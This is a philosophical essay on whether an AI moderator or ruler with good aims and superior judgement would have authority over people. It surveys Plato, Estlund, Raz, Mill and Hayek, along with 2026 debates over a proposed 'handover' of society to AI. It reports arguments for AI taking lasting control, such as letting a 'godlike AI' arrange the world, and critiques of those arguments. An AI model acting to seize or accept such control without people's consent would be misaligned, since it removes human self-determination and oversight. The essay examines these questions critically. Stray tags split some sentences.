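Suppose a social network tests an AI moderator for a year and finds that its goal is a fair and accurate public record and that it judges posts better than any human reviewer. Many people would conclude that it should have the final say over what stays up. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether good aims and better judgement give someone the right to decide, usually with human experts in mind.

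### Plato's ship

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship. The owner is big and strong but a little deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how. They drug the owner or get him drunk, take over the ship, and call anyone who helped them a fine navigator. They call the one man who has studied the stars and the winds a useless stargazer.

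Plato's argument for rule by the wise runs roughly as follows:

1. Governing well is a skill, like navigation or medicine.
2. The skill depends on knowledge, including knowledge of what is good for people.
3. Only a few people can acquire this knowledge.
4. So those few should rule.

Plato does not assume that clever people are good. The future rulers of his ideal city go through decades of education and are tested to see whether fear or pleasure can shake their convictions. They spend fifteen years in practical posts and don't rule until they are fifty. They are allowed almost no property, so that they have little to gain from power. Plato therefore attends to aims, judgement and even assurance before he gives anyone power. But once he has found people who know best, he thinks it obvious that they should rule.

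A common reply to the claim that knowing better gives a right to decide is that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the ship's owner chooses which port. This is a good reply to an expert who has only narrow intelligence. But Plato would answer that his rulers also know which ports are worth reaching, and the moderator in our example also has good judgement, so the reply doesn't work against either.

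Plato often compares ruling to medicine, but this comparison creates more difficulty for his argument. A surgeon who knows that an operation would save a patient's life still may not perform it if the patient understands the risk and refuses. Her knowledge gives the patient an excellent reason to agree, but it doesn't give her the right to operate without consent. Plato's defenders have a serious reply, which is that the patient mainly risks his own life, while ignorant voters impose their mistakes on everyone. A modern critic of democracy has built an argument on this difference.

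### Experts and bosses

The American philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims. The truth claim is that political questions have better and worse answers, whatever a vote decides. The knowledge claim is that some people know those answers better than others. The authority claim is that their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund rejects the authority claim, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts the truth claim and is willing to grant the knowledge claim.

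Denying that anyone knows better, as many defenders of democracy prefer to do, would be a weak defence against an AI moderator. There was a reason the Associated Press's vote counts changed in Los Angeles, and a good model might well know it when most voters didn't. Estlund's objection applies even if the model is always right.

Suppose a woman concludes that her neighbour, whom a jury has acquitted of murder, is guilty. Even if she is correct, she may not imprison him. But if the jury had convicted an innocent man after a fair trial, the prison would have been entitled to hold him while he appealed. The right to imprison people comes from a procedure that people can accept and that tends to get things right, not from being correct about a particular case.

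Estlund argues that nobody has authority over another person without a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. If a man rejects a judge because of her race, his view doesn't qualify and his objection doesn't count. But a mistaken view can still qualify. Even if the pope really knew God's will, a sensible atheist could refuse to be governed on that basis.

The requirement makes it very hard to name the experts who should rule. Suppose someone proposes extra votes for university graduates. Education may well improve people's political judgement, but graduates also tend to be richer, and they may share biases that nobody has identified. A reasonable person could suspect that these biases do more harm than the education does good. Estlund doesn't ask her to prove it, because the burden of proof is on those who want power over her. Majority voting avoids this problem, since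 it doesn't rank citizens by wisdom.

Appointing an AI doesn't rank citizens either, because no graduate gains power over a plumber, and its defenders could rightly call this an advantage. But a model may have hidden biases, just as a social class may. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued Japanese lives above American ones, which was discovered only through a special study. The people who train the model also gain influence that the plumber doesn't have.

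Mathematics is different because nobody has to defer. Anyone with the right software can check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis without having an opinion about Claude's values. Estlund's objection would be much weaker if a moderator's rulings came with proofs like that, but no software can check whether a mother should be allowed to spell out the slur a stranger called her son.

The weak point in Estlund's argument is that he leaves "qualified" largely undefined. A well-tested AI easily passes his test if we count everyone who distrusts it as unqualified. But if we disqualify almost nobody, a conspiracy theorist can veto the health ministry and an anarchist can veto majority rule. Estlund gives a good reason to think that knowledge isn't enough for authority, but he is less clear about what would be enough.

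### A right to competent decisions

Another American philosopher, Jason Brennan, uses juries to argue for the other side. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) and *Against Democracy* (2016), he imagines a murder trial in which the jurors ignore the evidence, follow a bizarre conspiracy theory, or convict the defendant because they dislike people like him. They would wrong the defendant even if he were guilty. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competence and good faith from anyone who imposes high-stakes decisions on them. Elections impose such decisions on everybody, and many voters know very little about what they are voting on.

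Brennan's reply to Estlund is clever because it claims only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, not that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. If it is fair to ask experts what entitles them to rule, it is also fair to ask this of a majority that knows nothing about the law it has just imposed.

Brennan prefers some form of *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know more, if it would produce better decisions than democracy. In one form he has defended, everyone votes, takes a short quiz on basic political facts, and says which demographic groups they belong to. Statisticians then estimate how the same public would have voted if everyone had done well on the quiz.

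Suppose 100 people vote on whether to allow new flats in their town:

| | Passed the quiz | Failed the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | 9 of 10 in favour | 20 of 40 in favour |
| Homeowners | 12 of 40 in favour | 2 of 10 in favour |

In an ordinary vote, the flats lose with 43 of 100 votes. If only those who passed the quiz could vote, the flats would still lose, with 21 of 50, and homeowners would cast four-fifths of the votes. Brennan's method instead counts all 50 renters as voting like the informed renters (90% in favour) and all 50 homeowners as voting like the informed homeowners (30%). That gives 45 + 15 = 60 votes, so the flats win.

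The method gives renters their full weight even though they did worse on the quiz, which answers part of Estlund's worry about graduates. But the result depends on the opinions of ten renters, and on whoever wrote the quiz and chose to group people by housing instead of age or income.

Brennan's principle is also a strong argument for AI moderators. In the Los Angeles case, human raters failed to approve an accurate correction. An election worker who faced threats because of that rumour could reasonably say that she deserved more competent treatment. And if Meta is right that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers, insisting on human reviewers also harms people whose posts they misjudge and the newer systems would have judged correctly.

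However, disqualifying one decision-maker doesn't give anyone else the right to decide. A defendant with an incompetent jury can demand a new trial, but the passer-by who is best at weighing evidence can't take over the case. The right to competence also applies to each decision, so the woman in Sydney would have grounds to complain about any checker that hadn't looked at the evidence for her post, however accurate it was on average.

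### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that can be more favourable to experts. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person normally has authority over someone who would do better by following that person's instructions than by judging alone. Doing better means acting more successfully on reasons the follower already has, so a good authority serves the people who obey it.

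Raz thought that such an authority's instructions should replace people's own judgement, instead of being one more thing to consider. Suppose a reader uses an AI fact-checker that is right 85% of the time. In 10% of cases, she feels so sure of the opposite answer that she overrules it. In those cases, she is right 40% of the time and the AI is right 60% of the time. Her final accuracy is

$$0.85 - 0.10 \times (0.60 - 0.40) = 0.83$$

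So she would do better never to overrule it. But if she is a nurse and the claims are about her own hospital, she may be right more often than the AI, and then it has no authority over her on that subject. It could still have authority over her neighbour on the same claims. Raz's example was an expert on drugs who might not be subject to the government's authority on drug safety, although most other people are.

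In a 2006 article, *The Problem of Authority*, he stressed another condition, that getting the right answer has to matter more than deciding for yourself. A computer might choose a better husband for the nurse than she would, but most of us think she should choose her own.

An AI fact-checker can pass Raz's test quite easily. Someone who asks whether a photograph shows this week's flood already has reasons to want the truth and to avoid spreading a falsehood, and she has little interest in working it out for herself. She can rely on the AI for floods and ignore it on hospitals. The main difficulty is that she has to be able to tell where it is reliable, because Raz thought people must be able to find out who has authority over them. Grok makes this hard because it usually doesn't name its sources.

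An AI that removes posts is harder to justify than one that fact-checks them, even if both make the same judgements. People who know better than the fact-checker can ignore it, but they can't stop the remover from taking down their posts. If 90% of users would do better by deferring to the AI and 10% would do worse, the fact-checker could have authority over only the 90%, but the remover would impose its decisions on everyone.

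A person who writes a post also has reasons for doing so that have nothing to do with accuracy. She may want to argue for what she believes, or to find out from the replies whether she is wrong. On questions such as whether a war is just, taking part in the argument may matter more to her than ending up with the right opinion. Removing her post to protect her from error would not serve those aims.

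But Raz's test allows some removal. He thought coordination was one of the best grounds for authority. Drivers obey traffic lights because they couldn't cross a busy junction safely if each relied on their own judgement. Similarly, nearly all users have reason to want a network that isn't full of advertisements for fake pills, and none of them can achieve this alone. An AI could therefore have the authority to remove spam but not disputed claims about a vaccine.

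A network might reply that its users accepted its rules and are free to leave. That is a good answer for a birdwatching forum, but a weaker one for a network that candidates need in order to reach voters. The Brazilian court evidently thought so when it ordered Meta to treat both presidential campaigns equally.

Estlund would say that Raz still moves too quickly from being right to having authority over others. Raz can answer that his condition about deciding for yourself already rules out such authority in many cases. Much of their disagreement is therefore about which matters people should settle for themselves, alone or together, even if someone else would settle them better.

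### Models in elections and assemblies

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use language models to help groups make democratic decisions. The models summarise what people say, look for statements that many would support, chair discussions, or stand in for people by predicting their views. For example, researchers used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models could eventually take part in decisions on those people's behalf.

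In a project by Fish and colleagues, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should stay "well clear of formal democratic decision-making". They argue that some parts of democracy are valuable apart from their results, and that we should not automate them. People who have unequal power and disagree deeply also need fair and open procedures for settling their conflicts.

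A model that predicted people's votes with 99% accuracy and cast them automatically could still reverse the result of a close election. Brazil's 2022 presidential run-off had about 118.6 million valid votes, and Lula won by about 2.1 million. In the extreme case where all the model's mistakes favoured his opponent, about 1.2 million votes would switch sides. That would change the margin by about 2.4 million, and Lula would lose.

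Replacing an election with a perfect predictor of votes would still take something away from voters. Nobody would need to persuade them of anything, and they couldn't surprise themselves in the polling booth. A defender of the scheme could reply that many people find voting a chore and would gladly have their views counted without it. That seems true of some voters, but it supports letting people opt in, not replacing the election.

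Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about informal debate, in which people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. They think language models could strengthen democracy there, which supports AI fact-checkers that people can consult when they like. Debates on social networks are also informal, but a decision to remove a post is binding and often takes sides between people with conflicting values. The reasons for keeping models out of elections seem to apply to such decisions too, whether or not we classify them as formal.

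AI could also advise the people who make formal decisions. *Machine Advisors* (Špecián 2024) compares language models with the human experts who advise democratic assemblies. Experts are scarce and expensive, stick to narrow fields, and often can't explain themselves to outsiders. A model has no career to protect, is available at any hour, can answer a representative's follow-up questions in plain language, and can combine what economists and engineers know.

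An AI adviser's maker does have interests, however. If an assembly asked the adviser whether to tax AI companies, the company that trained it would care about the answer. Špecián doesn't assume that models are neutral. He expects invented facts to become rarer and worries more about advisers imposing their values. If the assembly were considering a higher pension age, an adviser could begin its summary with the national debt or with roofers whose knees give out at 60, and both versions could be accurate.

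Špecián's main safeguard is that the representatives still debate and vote. He also suggests training models for the role, teaching representatives to ask better questions, and having several AI advisers argue with each other and write dissenting opinions. The dissents would help in the pension case, because one adviser could speak for the roofers, but they would help less if the same company supplied all the advisers.

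His proposal fits Estlund's distinction well, since an adviser may know best without having the right to decide. But the representatives would have to keep using their own judgement. If they followed the model on every vote for ten years, it would be governing in practice, regardless of its formal role under the constitution.

### The case for a handover

In late 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether humanity should agree to a *handover*, which means deliberately giving AI systems lasting control over government or the direction of society.

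In October, the blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea in the essay *Against Against Handover*. He treats the state as a provider of services that people might automate, as they have automated others. He offers five proposals, from weakest to strongest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names five visions that appear to be the same: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

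Some of these names come from politics. The Turkish army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic, and it removed several elected governments. A night-watchman state does little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud. An AI in either role might leave most decisions to people, although the power to remove a government is considerable.

The last proposal has no such limits. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity", and would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Alexander would do this only if people had built the AI and determined to their own satisfaction that it was fully aligned.

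Alexander therefore assumes that people have already established that the AI has good aims, and asks what they should do then. He doesn't claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be benevolent. Teslo objects that nobody could ever verify an AI's aims. Even if people could, Alexander's argument would depend on the further claim that good aims give the AI authority.

His picture of the state resembles Raz's view of authority as a service. If the AI would run hospitals, courts and pensions far better than any government, people would follow their own reasons better by letting it do so. But people who hire a cleaning company decide what needs cleaning and can dismiss the company. A state provides services, but citizens also use it to decide which services they want and who should pay for them. Under Raz's test, we would still have to ask whether it matters more to get those decisions right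 or to make them ourselves.

It is also unclear what the AI should be aligned with. An article in Forethought's newsletter argues that if we hand over control, we should choose AIs that think carefully about morality and act on their conclusions, even when these differ greatly from current practice. Its author is very worried about locking in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans. The worry is reasonable, since most people in earlier centuries accepted practices that now seem appalling. But choosing such AIs makes consent harder, because people would have to agree to a ruler without knowing what it would come to believe.

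### Consent and self-determination

Teslo, a scientist and writer, had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay in November. She describes an employee of a leading AI company who calmly told her that he saw no option for humanity other than rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. It wasn't his preferred outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

Teslo finds it hard to see how such plans would include the consent of most of humanity, or what democracy would mean afterwards. Alexander, for example, requires that "we" be satisfied that the AI is aligned, but "we" could mean eight billion humans or a few hundred employees of one company.

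A worldwide referendum could, in principle, meet the objection about consent. Her other objection, about self-determination, would remain even if everyone voted yes. People in the new world might be comfortable, but they would no longer decide where their civilisation was going, and their grandchildren would never have voted on the change.

Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives a small example of what people might miss if an AI arranged the world. A friend of his, who had never tried to complete the game Pokémon Blue quickly, asked Claude to find a faster way through it. After a couple of days of prompting, the friend had a world record. The result was excellent, but it is hard to say that he had achieved very much. Humanity's successes under such an AI could be similar, with people contributing little to them.

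Alexander could answer that if people value governing themselves, a benevolent AI would let them do it, and might intervene only to prevent disasters. This is probably the best reply to Teslo, because it makes self-determination one of the things the AI provides. But people would then govern themselves only as long as the AI allowed it. That may be a serious loss even if the AI never interferes. Whether it is one is an old question about domination, and the answer doesn't depend on how wise the AI is.

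Estlund's requirement is also very hard to meet here. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots. Supporters of a handover need a justification that Moore could accept, because they want to put a ruler over him. Moore is only refusing to be ruled, so his reason doesn't have to be one that an atheist could accept.

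### Whether there is an alternative

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that people don't want a handover and that it isn't a good solution, but he complains that its opponents have nothing better to offer. He thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligent AI at all, either involves something worse or is too unstable to last.

Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who wants humans to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz says that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

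Competition is one reason human control could be unstable. Suppose two companies make the same product, and one lets AI run its purchasing while the other waits for managers to approve every order. If the AI is good at the job, the cautious company will lose money until it copies its rival. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, known as roon, who thinks organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals. Governments and armies could face the same pressure.

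Mowshowitz's argument is about what will happen. If a handover to AI is certain, people should prepare for it, but that certainty doesn't give the AI a right to rule. The argument matters in practice because an objection to handover won't help anyone unless people can act on it. But the argument applies only if someone builds superintelligent AI, and Mowshowitz himself says that not building it would avoid the choice.

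### The dispute over Anthropic

On 25 November, the news site Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, wrote that some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that called Anthropic's vision a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

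Other AI companies publicly took the opposite side. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei rejected the charge the same day and called it absurd. He wrote that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for the sake of efficiency or security. Castro reports that Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. This is essentially Estlund's position that a ruler might perform better and still have no right to rule.

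Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks automating such tasks further is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like his own.

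His earlier remarks mostly fit this distinction. In February, he said that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Raz's test gives a similar result. When a child runs into the road, the car needs to brake in time and it hardly matters who decides to brake, whereas it matters a great deal who chooses a country's laws.

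Some cases are harder to classify because they combine a task with a political decision. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagined one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. These systems would not only pay out money but also decide who deserves it, which is a central political question. Moderation can likewise range from deleting spam, which is a task, to deciding what people may say about an election, which looks much more like governing.

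People who have looked at Amodei's record disagree about what he really thinks. Mowshowitz finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, and doubts that the old slide went through full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Axios stands by its report. Amodei says publicly that he opposes government by AI, but the public evidence can't show how he or his colleagues would act if they had an AI they trusted completely.

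In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that AI companies are trying to make people obsolete, and that nobody voted for this or would if given the chance. If legitimacy matters as much as Amodei says, it should matter for the decision to build superintelligent AI as well as for decisions about what such an AI may do. Most inventions have not needed a public vote, as a company could point out, but most inventors don't expect their product to be capable of governing everyone.

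### What people say they would accept

Polls suggest that Americans would vote against a handover. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as successes. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo criticizes handover, but the firm tried to make its sample representative, and the AP-NORC result points in the same direction.

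Alexander could say that these respondents weren't picturing an AI that had already proved its benevolence and cured most diseases, and some of them might change their minds if they met one. But opinions that people might hold in future don't count as consent now. Even a majority in favour wouldn't be enough, because under Estlund's requirement the supporters would still need a justification that reasonable people in the minority could accept.

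## What is lost when one system judges the debate

Estlund objected that a wise ruler might still have no right to rule. Suppose a social network avoids this objection by holding a fair vote, in which a huge majority of users choose to give the final say over disputed posts to an AI wiser than any of them. Public debate could still be worse off, because some of the best arguments for free discussion apply even if the censor is wise and honest.

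### Mill and the wise emperor

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill used the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius as an example of a good man who acted as a censor. Mill considered him wiser and more devoted to truth than almost anyone of his time. Yet Marcus punished people for spreading Christianity, because he sincerely believed that it was false and would break up society. Mill told would-be censors to hold back unless they thought themselves wiser and better than Marcus. Historians disagree about how much Marcus had to do with the persecutions, but Mill's argument requires only that such a man could make such a mistake.

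No human censor could say that with a straight face, but the makers of a very capable AI might. So it matters which of Mill's reasons for free discussion would survive if they were right. He argued that we should not silence an opinion because:

1. it may be true;
2. it may be false but contain some truth that the accepted opinion lacks;
3. even if it is completely false, arguing against it keeps people aware of why the truth is true.

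An accurate AI judge weakens the objection that a removed opinion may be true, but doesn't eliminate it. If 95% of the posts the AI removes as false really are false, 50 of every 1,000 it removes are true. The AI can't identify those 50, because it judged all 1,000 to be false.

Mill considered the objection that governments have to act on uncertain opinions all the time, for example when they set taxes or go to war. He accepted this, but said that relying on an opinion because nobody has refuted it, though everyone was free to try, is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop people from trying. A health ministry can recommend a vaccine on today's evidence, but if it also has an AI remove every post that questions the vaccine, it takes away one of the public's reasons for trusting the recommendation. Mill said that people could not be so sure even of Newton's physics if nobody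 were allowed to question it, and half a century later Einstein showed that it was only approximately right.

The argument about partial truth depends on the kind of verdict the AI can give. If it can only leave a post up or take it down, removing a mostly false post also removes whatever is true in it. Much less is lost if the AI can write "the photograph is real, but it shows last year's flood". So a capable AI could answer much of this objection, as long as it can also identify what is missing from the accepted opinion.

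Mill's last argument holds even if the censor is always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes imaginary philosopher-kings who censor all false beliefs and no true ones. Mill's arguments about lost truth would not apply to them. But their subjects would hold true beliefs without knowing the reasons for them, which Mill called "dead dogma". He thought people easily give up such beliefs. A father who believes that vaccines are safe only because he has never heard anyone deny it may have no answer when a persuasive neighbour says they aren't.

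An AI could stand in for dissenters by arguing against the accepted view, probably better than most people who reject it. Mill might have objected, because he wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who "actually believe them". But he also praised the Catholic Church for listening to a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint, and a devil's advocate doesn't have to believe his own case. The main difference may be that a real believer keeps looking for evidence after losing the argument, while an AI playing a part stops when the conversation ends.

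Mill may also have overestimated the benefit of hearing false opinions. Flat-earthers can speak freely, yet most people still couldn't prove that the Earth is round. Falsehoods can also harm people, such as election workers who receive threats. Mill himself thought that a newspaper should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. His argument therefore allows an AI to remove incitement. It is also much weaker against an AI that labels a post and leaves it up, since people can still read the post and argue about it.

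### What the caretaker knows

Besides suppressing opinions, as Mill feared, a judge may never receive some of the relevant facts. The economist Friedrich Hayek raised this problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which asked whether a central planner could run an economy. He accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places. For example, a shipper makes a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. Planners can't get this knowledge from statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter for the decision.

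Public debate depends on this kind of knowledge too. Suppose a rumour spreads that officials have locked voters out of a polling station in a school. The caretaker knows that a pipe burst and that voting has moved to the gym next door. No expert knows this and it isn't online, so even an AI that had read everything ever published wouldn't know it until the caretaker shared it.

Defenders of AI can reply that she could now tell an AI what she knows. The planners Hayek had in mind received forms and totals, but millions of people can talk to a language model in their own words, and it can keep the details. Hayek said that local knowledge is useful only if the people who have it make the decisions or actively cooperate in them, and talking to an AI could count as cooperating. This reply answers most of his complaint about statistics.

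It works less well for knowledge that people don't realise they should pass on. The caretaker wouldn't think to report a burst pipe to a fact-checker, but she speaks up when she sees a rumour she knows is wrong. Other knowledge is hard to put into words, as when a nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse before she can say how. People can also lie. A trader who acts on a false belief loses money, but a campaign could get a thousand supporters to tell the AI the same false story without losing anything. And somebody has to keep finding things out, which people may do less once an AI will answer anyway, as the drop in Community Notes activity after Grok's arrival suggests.

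Hayek's argument doesn't show that public debate already uses local knowledge well. He admired prices because they let people respond to a change while knowing very little about it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why. Public debate has no mechanism that works as well. Reposting a rumour takes almost no effort, and the angriest version often spreads furthest. Hayek's argument is therefore a reason to keep the caretaker involved, but not to assume that the crowd will listen to her.

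### How mistakes come to light

The philosopher Karl Popper thought Plato had misdirected political philosophy by asking who should rule. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can't do too much damage. For an AI judge, this means asking less about how wise it is and more about how anyone would discover and correct its mistakes. Mill had similarly thought that we can rely on human judgement only while the means of correcting it are close at hand.

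Even if an AI reconsidered every verdict each night in light of new evidence, its own decisions could stop that evidence from arriving. Suppose people in a town fall ill after drinking tap water. The water company tests the supply and finds nothing wrong, so the AI removes the first few posts that blame the water. The next people to fall ill find nobody else with the same complaint, blame something they ate, and don't post about it. The complaints stop, which looks like confirmation that the AI was right.

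Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, describes differences in how people think as "distributed error detection". In the same controversy, one person may notice a safety risk, another a threat to civil rights, and a third a failing institution. His theory is speculative, but this part is plausible, and simple arithmetic shows what such differences are worth.

### Eleven checkers and one judge

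Suppose eleven fact-checkers each get 70% of true-or-false claims right, and that their mistakes are independent, so that one checker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. They decide by majority vote. The chance that at least six of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{11-k}\approx 0.92$$

Each checker is right only 70% of the time, but the group is right 92% of the time. If the checkers all copy the same source half the time instead of checking for themselves, and that source is also right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 81%, the average of 92% and 70%.

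A single AI judge that is right 95% of the time makes fewer mistakes than either group, but they also differ in other ways. The table shows the results over 1,000 claims and includes a combined system that follows the AI unless at least eight of the eleven independent checkers disagree with it.

| Who decides | Correct | Wrong verdicts | Wrong verdicts that nobody disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven independent checkers | 92% | 78 | 0 |
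| Eleven checkers who copy half the time | 81% | 189 | 150 |
| One AI judge | 95% | 50 | 50 |
| AI judge plus eleven independent checkers | 97% | 26 | 0 |

When the eleven independent checkers reach a wrong verdict, at least one of them almost always has the right answer, because the chance that all eleven are wrong is about two in a million. But when the AI is wrong, nobody in the system has the right answer. If public argument led people to correct half of the checkers' 78 mistakes, 39 would remain, fewer than the AI's 50.

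But this comparison is too favourable to the checkers. At least one of them would also dissent from about 902 of their 922 correct verdicts, so dissent alone is little help in identifying the wrong ones. If the same public argument wrongly overturned 5% of those 902, it would create about 45 new mistakes, and the checkers would be less accurate than the single system again. Free discussion corrects errors only if people are reasonably good at telling sound objections from bad ones.

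In the last row of the table, adding eleven mediocre checkers to an excellent AI judge cuts errors almost in half, because the checkers can overrule the AI when nearly all of them disagree with it. So even a network whose only goal is accuracy has a reason to keep other checkers. This works only if the checkers' errors are independent of the AI's. If they save time by asking the AI, they will agree with it when it is wrong, and the 26 errors will go back up to 50.

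The example also leaves out how errors are spread among readers. If each reader trusted one of the eleven checkers and ignored the rest, each would be misled on 30% of claims, compared with 5% under the AI. But on a typical claim, most of those readers would have the right answer and could tell the others, whereas an error by the AI would mislead everyone at once. If the AI wrongly confirmed that a candidate had withdrawn the evening before an election, there may be no time to correct the error before people vote.

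The example also leaves out who suffers from the errors. The AI's 50 mistakes might all concern one town or one religion. Human checkers can share a prejudice too, but if one misjudges someone, another may give that person a fair hearing. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) cites research suggesting that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even the best one. For example, if all employers use one hiring program, an applicant it underrates will be rejected everywhere.

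People can confirm that the AI is right 95% of the time only by comparing its verdicts with answers they have reached in some other way. If the other checkers close because the AI is more accurate, people will lose this means of detecting a later fall in its accuracy.

### Diversity and ability

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for diversity, in a theorem about people who try to improve a solution step by step until they get stuck. Under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group does better than a group of the best problem-solvers. The best tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places, while the random group contains someone who can find the next improvement.

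Sourati and colleagues write that groups of people who reason differently "consistently outperform" groups of the most able. This overstates the claim by Hong and Page, who said only that such groups *can* do so. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that their theorem's assumptions come close to containing its conclusion, and that we can learn little from it about real groups. The theorem also assumes that everyone recognises a better solution when they see it, which is reasonable for a crossword but not for a dispute about abortion. The eleven checkers make a weaker but safer case for diversity, because they show only that different mistakes are easier to catch than shared ones.

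### Do models narrow the range of ideas?

A society could use several AI systems to check claims if the systems make different mistakes, but ten that all make the same mistakes may be little better than one.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models respond similarly to requests that have no single right answer. They took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations, collected 50 responses to each from every model, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They converted each response into numbers representing its meaning and used these to score the similarity of pairs of responses, with a maximum of 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical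 motto for a self-help page.

Random pairs of responses scored only 0.1 to 0.2 for similarity, but most of them answered different requests, so they were bound to differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a fairer comparison, using pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. Of those pairs, 20% to 32% also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often, so there is still some real convergence, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

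The two teams also disagree about one example. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the responses seemed to fall into two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found more than two ideas, though one dominated: 80.5% of the responses used a river, 13.6% used a weaver, and the rest made many rarer comparisons. We also don't know whether people's answers would be more varied, since people have compared time to a river for thousands of years. Schaeffer and colleagues started a small trial to find out, but gave up because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from AI.

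They also tried telling models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. So developers may be able to reduce the sameness with little effort, though perhaps not by much.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' results is closer to an AI judge's work than the one on metaphors. They had 25 people rate each response in a set and compared the average ratings with scores from AI systems. The AI scores matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed, or when they thought the responses were about equally good. Some of this is expected, because small differences are harder to predict than large ones. But public debate is largely about questions on which people disagree, and a judge that scores one reasonable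 view well above another could settle those disagreements too soon.

A judge could also change what people think. In an opinion paper, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani review several relevant experiments. People who got ideas from ChatGPT produced more of them, in more detail, but the ideas were more like other people's. People who wrote about social media with the help of an opinionated model tended to adopt its opinion, and still held it in a survey afterwards. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions about values 1,000 times, its answers varied much less than people's and were closest to those of people in rich Western countries. In an earlier version of the paper, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) describe a study in which Indians who used AI to write about subjects such as food produced essays more like Americans'.

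A larger study, described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is more reassuring. Sourati and other colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and had three models rewrite thousands of them. The rewriting made the texts more alike in style but changed little of their meaning. Variation in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while 87% of the rewritten versions scored above 0.95 for similarity of meaning to the original.

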